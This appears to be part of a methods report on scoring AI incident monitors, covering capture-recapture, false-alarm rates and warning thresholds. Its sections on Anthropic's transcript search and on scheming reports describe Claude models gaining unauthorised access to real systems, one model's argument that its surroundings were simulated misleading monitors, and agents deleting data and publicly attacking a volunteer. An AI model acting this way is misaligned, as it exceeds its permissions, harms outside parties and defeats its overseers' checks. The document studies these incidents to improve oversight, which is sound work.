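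The crash list is much more complete for automated driving than for driver assistance. Robotaxis carry many sensors and usually send their data back to the company. Most cars with Level 2 driver assistance belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it, so the list for driver assistance is another incomplete one. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the data as statistically representative.

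Even the robotaxi reports need cleaning. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, studied Waymo's crashes in four cities and had to discard about a quarter of the reports. Some were duplicates, and others described crashes that happened off public roads or were too minor for anyone to have told the police. A scorer who kept those reports would understate a database's sensitivity by about a quarter.

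The official list also isn't wholly independent of the press. A company must report a crash once it has notice of it, and a news story counts as notice. NHTSA checks media reports for crashes that companies should have reported. So a crash covered in the news is a little more likely to be in both the official list and a news-based database. For robotaxis the effect is probably small, because the companies would have known about the crashes anyway.

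*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the news-based AI Incident Database, dated from July 2014 to February 2025. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in NHTSA's automated driving data for 2024. If all 75 incidents had happened in 2024, and each was a single crash, the database would have held 14% of that year's crashes, or 19% if a quarter of the official reports need discarding. Because the 75 incidents are spread over more than ten years, the database's sensitivity must be far lower.

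*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares how incidents in the database and collisions on California's official list rose and fell over time. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report any collision within ten days. The two series agreed little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. Chance agreement was 9.7%, which implies actual agreement of about 15%. The official series had five changepoints (dates when its level shifted), and only two of them appeared in the database.

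Anyone using the database to follow the trend in Californian collisions would therefore have been badly misled. But neither result measures sensitivity, because the study compared two series over time and did not look up individual crashes. Most official reports are also about minor damage, which no one would expect an incident database to cover.

A fairer test would keep only the crashes that caused a death or a hospital visit, remove duplicates using NHTSA's incident numbers, and look for each remaining crash in the database. NHTSA's files give the month, the vehicle and a short narrative, which should usually be enough to find a match. The scorer would also have to apply the same criteria to the whole period. Otherwise sensitivity would appear to improve in June 2025 because companies had stopped reporting some of the crashes that the database never recorded.

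### Capture-recapture

Where no official list exists, two incomplete ones may do. Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed. If the first list has n1 events, the second has n2, and m events are on both, the estimated total is

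N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose database A holds 60 events, database B holds 40, and 12 are in both. A then has 12 of B's 40 events, or 30%. If A also has 30% of all events, the total is 60 / 0.30 = 200. The estimate of A's sensitivity is this 30%, or m / n2, where m is the number of events in both databases and n2 is the number in B.

The simple formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it breaks down when there is no overlap at all. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

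N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the two databases this gives 61 × 41 / 13 − 1, or about 191. The variance of the estimate is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))

which comes to about 1,421 here, for a standard error of 38. A rough 95% interval for the total runs from 117 to 265, so A's sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 51%. With 12 shared events, it is hard to do better.

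That interval accounts only for chance variation. The method also assumes that being on one list makes an event no more likely to be on the other, which is almost certainly false for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially the same sources.

Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur and newspapers report 200 of them. Database A includes 60% of the reported events, or 120, and database B includes 50%, or 100. If a reported event's inclusion in one database is independent of its inclusion in the other, 60 events will be in both. The formula estimates the total as 120 × 100 / 60 = 200, which is the number of events reported in newspapers. A's sensitivity therefore seems to be 60%, but A includes only 12% of the 1,000 events that occurred.

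Capture-recapture can correct for the funnel's filters where the two databases differ, mainly capture and scope. The overlap between the databases contains no information about the 800 events that never reached a newspaper, because neither could have included them, and adding a third database that also relies on the press would not help.

Errors can also make the estimated total too high. If the scorer overlooks three of the 12 matches between the first pair of databases, the simple estimate rises from 200 to 267 and A's sensitivity falls to 22.5%. Duplicates can also raise the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding events, which matters for the OECD's monitor in particular. Two databases that specialise in different languages would have the same effect, because they would overlap less than chance predicts. A scorer can't assume that errors in opposite directions will cancel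 out.

Researchers have pooled AI incident databases, but they don't report the figures the formula needs. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents that involved children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the public repository AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They excluded duplicates, which a scorer would want to count. If they recorded an event found in two databases under only one of them, 47 is a minimum, and the AI Incident Database held at least 3.5% of the pool, perhaps a good deal more.

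Ledford also has figures from both databases, but dividing one by the other would be meaningless because they cover different things. The OECD monitor's 600 entries about workers are for the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, and 35% of them are about future threats. The 57 from the AI Incident Database come from its whole history and exclude speculation.

For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases involving chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database and three in the OECD's monitor, but they don't say how many were in both. The total estimated with Chapman's formula depends heavily on that overlap.

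| Cases in both databases | Estimated total | Sensitivity of the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 22% |
| 1 | 13 | 46% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 72% |
| 3 | 6 | 100% |

The last row is easy to misread. If all three of the OECD's cases were also in the AI Incident Database, a careless scorer would report perfect sensitivity, when the overlap would only mean that both had picked up the most famous cases. Even the estimate of 27 covers only tragedies that could have made the news, not all the conversations in which a chatbot failed somebody, which probably number in the millions.

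A second list would be more useful if it came from a source other than the press. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls for insurers to build a shared incident database that includes private data from policyholders. Companies have a financial reason to tell their insurer about a loss, even one they would never announce. Insurance records would still miss people who have no policy to claim on, but they would include some events that newspapers could not have known about.

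### A second, wider search

An organisation that monitors its own records can also estimate what it missed by searching again, more widely. Anthropic did this in 2026 with transcripts, the logs of what its Claude models do in tests and training. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

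In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, when it noticed a set that the first review had not covered. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

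These numbers measure several different things that are easy to confuse. The table gives exact 95% intervals, which show the range of true detection rates reasonably consistent with so few cases.

| What the figure measures | Found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at the time | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 60% |
| First review, all four incidents | 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| First review, only the runs it covered | 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |

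Anthropic's system caught none of the four incidents as they happened. The earliest of the first three dated from April, about three months before the review, and the January incident took about seven months to find. The organisations affected in the first three had not noticed either. The first review did fairly well as a search of old records, but four incidents are too few to distinguish a poor search from an excellent one. The intervals are wide, but they should be wider still, because they treat the incidents as independent and all four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built.

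Counting runs instead of incidents makes the first review look a little better. One incident consisted of four runs against the same target, so the review found six of the seven runs, or 86%. But those four runs were near repeats, and whoever found one would very likely have found the others, so incidents seem the better unit.

The second and third rows of the table differ because of a gap in coverage. As far as anyone knows, the first review missed the January incident because the transcript was not among those it read. Anthropic says that it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI model looks for the relevant material, and that this search overlooked the whole set of transcripts that included this one. A better detector would not have helped, because it would have read the same 141,006 runs. The remedy is a full inventory of transcripts. A better detector would have been needed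 if the review had read the January transcript and still missed the incident. Where they can, scorers should separately report the share of incidents whose transcripts were reviewed and the share of those incidents that the review caught, since overall sensitivity is one multiplied by the other.

The wider search is more reassuring about coverage than about detection. It found all four known incidents again, but Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The first stage also discarded 98% of the transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access, so the second stage never examined them.

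A more serious concern is that the readers may share a weakness. Anthropic later tried several automated monitors on the known incidents. One set of filters would have blocked all three main incidents, and another would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's written reasoning missed the incident with Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted that model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The wider search did catch that incident. Still, an equally persuasive transcript that misled one Claude reader might well mislead another, and a second search would then repeat the first one's error.

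The first search found three incidents, the second found four, and three were in both, so Chapman's capture-recapture formula estimates a total of exactly four, with none left to find. But it would give the same estimate if both searches were unable to detect the same ten additional incidents. METR's investigation could provide a better check. Its agreement includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its staff could search them with their own tools.

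At least one related case lies outside Anthropic's count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. If the count includes all unauthorised actions by Claude models on real systems during safety tests, there are at least five known incidents, and Anthropic's first review found 60% of them. Anthropic could hardly have found the fifth in its own cybersecurity tests, but a score for how well the world's monitors cover such incidents should include it.

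Legal reporting duties would not have produced a fuller list. As The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, they begin only when a company knows of an incident. The same is true of the vehicle crash reports, but robotaxi companies usually know of a crash at once. Anthropic did not learn of a January incident until August, and few other developers could afford a transcript search like Anthropic's.

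### Bounds on what stays unknown

When the total number of events is uncertain, a scorer can still put upper and lower bounds on sensitivity. The upper bound is the number of events the monitor recorded divided by the number of distinct events that anyone is known to have found. Database A has 60 events and database B has 40, with 12 in common, so together they hold 88 distinct events. A's sensitivity therefore can't be more than 60 / 88, or 68%, and the bound falls if anyone finds another event that A missed. The bound holds even if the two databases aren't independent.

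A lower bound on sensitivity requires a limit on the number of events that nobody has found. Without that limit, we can still calculate how many such events would change the verdict. Anthropic's first review found three of the four known incidents. If it also missed u unknown incidents, its sensitivity is 3 / (4 + u), which is 60% for one unknown incident and 50% for two. So anyone who says that the review found most of the incidents is assuming that at most one is still undiscovered.

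Serious incidents are too rare to test this by checking a random sample of the transcripts that the wider search set aside. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not escalate, and found no incidents. They could say with 95% confidence that the rate of incidents was below about 3 in 10,000, but there could still be about 140,000 incidents in the full set. To rule out five or more at the same confidence level, they would have to read about 45% of the transcripts, or 213 million, without missing an incident.

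Planting test cases takes much less work. Someone outside the search team adds realistic made-up incidents to the transcripts, and the scorer counts how many the search finds. If it finds 20 out of 20, its sensitivity to incidents of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Finding 59 out of 59 would raise that lower bound to 95%. The planted cases have to be varied and hard to spot, and some should include the sort of reasoning that misled Anthropic's monitor. The result applies only to transcripts that the search covers, so planting would not have revealed the set that the first review left out unless someone had planted a case there.

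For some themes the bounds are too wide to be useful. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries on deepfake investment scams in the AI Incident Database for 2025, representing between 23 and 970,166 victims. They estimated that the type of scam most closely associated with deepfakes had about 1.24 million victims, by scaling up FBI complaints to account for victims who never reported. Measured in victims, the database's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0.002% to 78%. Their rule is to give no estimate when the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude. This one covers more than four, so a scorer should leave the sensitivity for that theme blank.

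## False alarms and warnings that nothing followed

A scorer can calculate a monitor's precision from its alerts alone, but the false alarm rate also requires a list of the insignificant candidates that the monitor did not flag, and hardly anyone keeps one. Scorers need both measures because, when significant outcomes are rare, a monitor can look good on one and bad on the other.

### Base rates

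Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate themes will prove significant. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% flags 8 of the 10. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 50 of the other 990, so its precision is only 14% despite the low false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and its precision would be about 45%.

Statisticians call the share of candidates that prove significant the base rate. If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then

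precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

With a base rate of 1%, better sensitivity barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 10 significant themes but still had a 5% false alarm rate would have a precision of 17%. The false alarm rate matters much more because it applies to 990 themes instead of 10. At 80% sensitivity, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.8% for most alerts to be right.

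In the two-by-two table, 10 of the invented monitor's 60 themes proved significant, and the monitor had a false alarm rate of 28% and a precision of 33%. If only 10 in 1,000 themes had proved significant, its precision would have been 2.5% with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. It is therefore unfair to compare the precision of a monitor of common harms, such as deepfake scams, with that of a monitor of rare ones, such as AI-assisted biological attacks.

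The usual remedy is to check each alert a second time. An equally accurate second test of the roughly 58 alerts would confirm about 6.4 of the 8 correct ones and about 2.5 of the false ones. Precision would rise to 72%, but sensitivity would fall to 64%. Anthropic's two-stage transcript search worked this way. Precision rises less if the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Building the missing negatives

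Calculating a false alarm rate requires a list of candidate themes drawn up before the outcomes are known. A scorer who makes the list afterwards will remember the themes that made the news and forget many that came to nothing. The monitor's false alarm rate will look too high if the forgotten themes are ones it ignored, and its precision will look too high if they are ones it flagged.

Old lists made for another purpose can help in scoring warnings. Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies over technology in 1977, and about a generation later Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 of its health alarms. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, 18 had been valid warnings and 13 had not. Mazur did not choose the cases himself, so he could not favour those that supported a theory. But the cases were all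 alarms, so they give a precision of 58% and no false alarm rate. Hazards that nobody raised an alarm about are missing. Mazur also found that the volume of news coverage was unrelated to whether an alarm was true, so a scorer shouldn't treat heavy coverage as confirmation.

For AI, the candidate themes should come from sources other than the monitor. To test a monitor as of January 2024, a scorer could collect themes from academic lists of AI risks, replies to government consultations and submissions that incident databases had rejected, all dated 2023 or earlier. After merging duplicates and making the themes similarly broad, the scorer would draw a random sample. One pair of readers would search the monitor's frozen record for each theme, and another pair would judge the outcomes without knowing what the monitor had flagged.

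A small random sample of the unflagged themes is enough to estimate the false alarm rate closely. In the 1,000-theme example, the monitor leaves about 942 themes unflagged and only 2 of them prove significant, so researching 100 would be enough. The same 100 would give a very poor estimate of sensitivity. If none proved significant, up to about 3% of the unflagged themes, or 28, could still be significant, and the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 22%. It is better to measure sensitivity by starting from the outcomes and checking whether the monitor had flagged them.

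Whoever compiles the list of themes can lower the false alarm rate without improving the monitor. Adding 1,000 far-fetched themes that no monitor would flag cuts the rate from 5% to 2.5% but leaves precision unchanged. False alarm rates are therefore comparable only between monitors tested on the same list.

### Four kinds of apparent false alarm

An alert without a significant outcome may belong to any of four kinds:

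- The event never happened, or AI had no part in it.
- The event happened but stayed minor.
- The time allowed for the outcome is not up.
- The warning led somebody to prevent the harm.

Some false alarms occur because a monitor fails to check its evidence, as when it passes on a faked screenshot or attributes an ordinary software fault to AI. Others occur because it misjudges the importance of a real but trivial event. Counting the two kinds separately helps because better fact-checking will reduce only the first.

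Precision should cover only alerts whose full period has passed. A scorer who allowed only 12 months would have called the AI Incident Database's entry on the Belgian chatbot death a false alarm, because the Garcia suit came more than 12 months afterwards. Recent alerts should be left out even if they have already come true. If a monitor issued 20 alerts last spring, of which 3 have come true and 17 are pending, counting the 3 and leaving out the 17 would give a precision of 100%.

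### Alleged false alarms in health and environmental regulation

Researchers have tried to sort false alarms like this in health and environmental policy. The precautionary principle is the idea that officials should sometimes act against a serious possible harm before the proof is complete, and its critics say it leads to needless regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found the cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts. Four works, including Mazur's book, supplied most of them.

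For each case, Hansen and Tickner consulted reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, using journal articles only if neither existed. They confirmed a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
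| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced.

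The figures support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Since all 88 cases began as alleged false alarms, 4 in 88 is neither a false alarm rate nor a precision. Among the 32 cases classed as either real or false, one in eight was false. Another 32 cases were unsettled. If all of them turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the 88 cases.

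The unsettled cases may stay unsettled for a long time. The International Agency for Research on Cancer needs strong evidence to class a substance as probably not carcinogenic, and Hansen and Tickner could point to only one substance in that class. It would be just as hard to prove that an AI risk will never materialise. Scoring is easier with a deadline, because the scorer only has to determine whether significant harm occurred within, say, 24 months.

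Regulatory action is also the wrong test of a monitor's warnings. Hansen and Tickner exclude the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. But they also report that large studies found no link, so a monitor that had flagged the vaccine would have raised a false alarm.

The main critic is Cox (2007), whose *Regulatory False Positives* replied to an earlier version of the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argues that Hansen and colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks as real even though nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated claimed statistical associations as known causes, and they took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin had endangered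 them. With such criteria, they would have found few false alarms even if there were many.

Cox seems to have a point. Hansen and Tickner's list of real risks includes the Sydney water scare of 1998, when the authorities told residents to boil their water after tests indicated large numbers of parasites. Health surveys found no consistent increase in illness, and experts later disagreed about whether the parasites had been there. Hansen and Tickner do accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. People who score AI monitors should publish their full lists of cases for the same reason.

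### The prevention defence

If a warning isn't followed by harm, the people who run the monitor can always say that the warning prevented the harm. This is sometimes true, but if scorers accept the claim without evidence, they can never count a warning as a false alarm.

The swine flu case shows how to test the claim. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so the US government set out to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans. About 40 million had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. No epidemic followed, but the vaccine can't be the reason, because the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including among the 160 million Americans who had not received it.

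The argument that acting on a warning prevented the harm is stronger for nitrites, which preserve cured meat but can form carcinogens called nitrosamines in the body. Critics later called the concern one of the great unfounded health scares. In 1978 US regulators made producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of nitrosamines. The regulators had therefore reduced exposure to a known hazard, although we can't tell from this how many cancers they prevented.

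These cases suggest what evidence a scorer should ask for:

- A record from the time shows that somebody acted because of the warning.
- The action reached most of the people or systems at risk.
- Something measurable between the cause and the harm changed, as the nitrosamine levels did.
- The harm did occur where nobody acted.

The last is the most convincing, because it comes closest to showing what would have happened without the warning. Suppose a monitor warns that a new AI model can help beginners hack into hospitals, its developer blocks such requests, and no attacks follow. If an equally capable model is freely available without the block, and nobody uses it to attack hospitals either, the block probably prevented very little. If attacks using the unprotected model multiply, that is good evidence that the warning was not a false alarm.

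Until there is such evidence, the alert should count as a false alarm. Where the evidence is good but not conclusive, the scorer can show how precision changes with the way the alert is counted. Of the invented monitor's 21 alerts, 14 were followed by no significant outcome. If prevention were plausible for 3 of those 14, precision would be 33% if the 3 were counted as false alarms, 39% if they were excluded and 48% if they were counted as successes.

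### Social media reports of scheming

Low base rates are a particular problem when looking for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched for it on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Their method is an early attempt at a monitor that doesn't rely on the press.

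The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with a term for scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, passed 183,420 of them. The abstract calls these "transcripts", but they are posts that might contain evidence of scheming. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, with instructions to be conservative. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After merging duplicates and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 separate incidents.

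The count depends heavily on where they set the threshold.

| Minimum score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

A score of 5 means there is clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored 5. The one that scored 8 involved an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

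The 698 incidents are also "scheming-related", a wider category than scheming that covers behaviour that is either covert or misaligned. For example, an agent that openly deletes files against instructions qualifies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that in some of the most harmful cases, including deleted databases, the AI may have misunderstood its task. Many of the incidents could therefore be real events but false alarms about scheming.

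To test their scoring, the researchers had two experts score 52 posts by the same rules. The experts' agreement was 0.70 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the best result of nine models. This result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified. They give no precision figure, which would require checking a random sample of the 698.

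Few of the 183,420 posts were relevant, so Claude Opus 4.6 had to reject more than 99% of them. If it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be false alarms. If it wrongly accepted one in 400, more than half of the 895 would be. A test on 52 posts is much too small to distinguish between these error rates.

Merging duplicates also introduced a few errors. The researchers rightly counted 112 posts about an agent that deleted a user's emails as a single incident. But they counted five posts about the coding platform Replit as five incidents, although they described two of them as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up.

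Their most striking result is that incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first selection rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If incidents had kept pace with the 1.7-fold rise in discussion, there would have been about 112 in the last month. More discussion of the same kind therefore can't explain the increase, and the statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation.

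A constant rate of scoring errors can't explain the rise either. Suppose that half of the first month's 65 incidents were false. At the same error rate per post, about 56 of the last month's incidents would have been false, and genuine incidents would have risen about eightfold, a larger rise than the one recorded.

The error rate may not have been constant, though. After a few famous cases, people might have started to describe ordinary software mistakes as disobedience, or to post clearer screenshots that received higher scores. Use of AI agents was also growing. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running them, appeared in November 2025 and features in several incidents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could rise fivefold without any model becoming more inclined to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

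Experts could check whether the error rate had changed by judging random samples from the first and last months without knowing the dates. AI companies could also publish how many tasks their agents perform, so that researchers could calculate incidents per task. For now, the study supports a warning that reports of such behaviour are rising quickly, but it is weak evidence that the models are getting worse.

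### Choosing a threshold

Economists who try to predict financial crises have long debated how readily to issue a warning. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 indicators on data from 18 rich countries. They explain that researchers usually judge an indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, the false alarm rate divided by the sensitivity. Random warnings score 1, and lower is better. The monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate scores about 0.06.

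The ratio is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. Suppose the same monitor could use either of two stricter thresholds for its 1,000 themes.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8 | 2 | 49.5 | 14% | 0.063 |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 9.9 | 34% | 0.020 |
| Very strict | 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.010 |

The very strict threshold has the best ratio but misses nine of the ten significant themes. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) note in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* that the ratio tends to favour such extreme thresholds when crises are rare.

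Alessi and Detken instead calculate a loss that depends on how much the user dislikes each kind of error:

L = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (false alarm rate)

Here θ is the weight on misses, between 0 and 1. They call a warning system useful if its loss is smaller than the loss from either always or never sounding the alarm. With θ at 0.5, the losses are 0.125 for the loose threshold, 0.255 for the strict one and about 0.45 for the very strict one. Always or never sounding the alarm would give a loss of 0.5, so all three thresholds are useful and the loose one is best.

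Equal weights are less even-handed than they look. The misses are a share of 10 themes and the false alarms a share of 990, so at θ = 0.5 one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed a loss that takes the base rate into account. In effect, it adds up the individual errors:

L = μ × (misses / N) + (1 − μ) × (false alarms / N)

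N is the number of candidates, and μ is the weight on a single miss. When μ is 0.5, a miss and a false alarm count equally. The loose threshold then produces 51.5 errors, while a monitor that never issued a warning would produce only 10. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) notes that an imperfect model can easily do worse than never issuing a warning, and describes this as a basic difficulty of predicting rare crises.

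The choice therefore depends on how many false alarms one miss is worth.

| One miss costs as much as | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 false alarm | Never warn |
| 1 to 2.2 false alarms | Very strict threshold |
| 2.2 to 13 false alarms | Strict threshold |
| 13 to 470 false alarms | Loose threshold |
| More than 470 false alarms | Flag everything |

Alessi and Detken (2014) objected in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, a reply to Sarlin, that his results change too much with small changes in the weight and that policymakers would find the method hard to use. In this example, raising μ from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the best choice from the strict threshold to the loose one. But that small change makes a miss count as much as 19 false alarms instead of 9. Stating the weight in false alarms, as in the table, makes this easier to see and to argue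 about.

The threshold should also be fixed in advance. Sarlin and von Schweinitz found that thresholds chosen to fit past crises tend to do worse on new data, because they partly fit noise. They recommend deriving the threshold only from how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a monitor publishes probabilities, a user who considers a miss k times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + k), which is 20% when k is 4. AI monitors have far fewer past outcomes to learn from than economists do, so the danger of fitting noise is probably greater.

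People will disagree about how to weigh false alarms against misses because the two harm different people. Alessi and Detken thought that central bankers usually fear false alarms more, because the public would blame them for ending a boom over nothing, whereas after a missed crisis they could still soften the damage with loose monetary policy. Even a correct warning might earn them criticism, since nobody would see the crash they had averted. People who lose their jobs in a crash might well weigh the two differently. With AI, a false alarm hurts the company that delays a product, while a miss hurts the people whom the product harms. A scorer should therefore show results for several relative weights of false alarms and misses, not only the one that suits the monitor's funders.

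If the possible harm is many times larger than the benefits at stake, a fairly weak suspicion may justify action. The US National Academies attribute this argument to a 1978 analysis by Page, who weighed the severity and probability of each error. The argument is less persuasive if acting on a false alarm uses up resources needed elsewhere or creates new dangers, both of which the National Academies also discuss.

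The swine flu alarm was false, yet the officials may have been right to act on what they knew. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. A vaccine that could prevent a similar loss would have paid for itself on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5%. Legal claims later raised the bill to well over $200 million, which moves the break-even chance nearer 6%. These figures leave out the people the vaccine harmed, but also the 33,000 who died in the 1968 pandemic.

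False alarms also make later warnings less effective. Mazur observes that they waste money, frighten people and reduce regulators' credibility in dealing with the next risk. Operators who see many positive tests and no illness can also easily become complacent. In Walkerton, Ontario, seven people died from contaminated drinking water in 2000, after years of bad test results that had not led to the necessary improvements.

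Competing AI companies may distrust even a true warning from a rival. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two labs that can share evidence of danger with each other. If one lab discloses selectively to make a risk look worse, the other has reason to distrust the evidence, so an exaggerated alarm could do lasting damage. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

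Keeping the first response limited can reduce the harm from false alarms. In 1976 a member of the US vaccine advisory committee suggested producing the swine flu vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some colleagues thought distribution would then take too long, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. AI monitors could similarly use a loose threshold for alerts that only prompt further investigation and a much stricter one for alerts that might lead a government to withdraw a model.

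## Later regulatory action as the standard

Official action is an attractive gold standard because laws, orders and lawsuits are public and dated, and the scorer doesn't influence them. Drug safety researchers have scored their warning systems this way for years, and their experience shows that compiling a fair list of official acts takes a lot of work.

### A dated list of drug reactions

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators. Researchers search the reports for signals, pairs of a drug and a reaction that are reported together more often than expected. To test a search method, they need a list of reactions that turned out to be real. The main lists used to consist of well-known reactions, so a good score on them didn't show that a method could find new reactions.

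In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) built a list of new reactions from changes to drug labels. They took the safety changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in 2013 for tablets and capsules, and split them into 975 combinations of drug, reaction, date and label section. Ten rules then removed most of these. The rules excluded muscle pain with the breast cancer drug Arimidex because a 2009 label already mentioned it, and "hypersensitivity" because it was too general to search for. Other rules removed reactions that had shown up in trials before the drug went on sale, or that the FDA had inferred from a related drug.

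Only 91 combinations remained. The researchers merged brands that shared an active ingredient and combined different names for the same condition, which left 62 pairs. They recorded the month of the earliest label change for each pair.

They also made 75 negative controls by pairing drugs and reactions at random from those already on the list and keeping the pairs where the drug's label did not mention the reaction. Each drug and reaction appears about as often among the controls as among the real cases, so a method can't do well simply by flagging notorious drugs or common reactions.

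A fair test of early detection uses only data from before the label change. Once a reaction is public knowledge, doctors may report it more readily or prescribe the drug differently, so later data can partly reflect that knowledge. In *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015) found that, for liver injury with the antibiotic telithromycin, the median delay between the injury and the report to the FDA fell from 327.5 days before the FDA's public advisory to 16 days after it.

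Harpaz and colleagues ran the FDA's standard algorithm on the agency's database of reports. Using only reports up to the end of 2012, it scored a real reaction higher than a control about 82% of the time (chance would give 50%). Using only reports up to the end of 2007, at least five years before the label changes, it did so 70% of the time.

They also searched an index of medical articles. If one article linking a drug to a reaction counts as an alert, their counts give three of the measures that someone scoring AI risk monitors would want.

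| Articles published by the end of | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 27 / 62 (44%) | 5 / 75 (7%) | 27 / 32 (84%) |
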